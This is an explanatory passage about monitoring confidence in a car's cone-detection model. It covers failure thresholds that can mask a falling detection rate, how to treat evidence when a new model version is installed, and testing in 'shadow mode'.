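The failure threshold matters just as much. A frame fails only if the detector misses at least half of the cones, so a detector that missed one in five in every frame would never fail. The software would keep raising confidence in it, even though its detection rate had fallen from 96% to 80%. The researchers acknowledge that thresholds may need extensive tuning. They also suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists, to avoid constant switching between responses, but this would delay the prompt warning that the penalty provides.

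These updates do not settle how to treat existing evidence when the carmaker installs a new model. Carrying over all the evidence about version 1 could hide a serious decline. If version 2 found only 80 of its first 100 cones, the combined detection rate would still be 95%. Discarding the old evidence would be safer, but the team would have little evidence at release. The researchers mention a useful compromise of running the updates in "shadow mode", where the new model processes real driving data without controlling the car. The carmaker could then gather evidence about version 2 before release, but someone would still have to label the pedestrians it missed.
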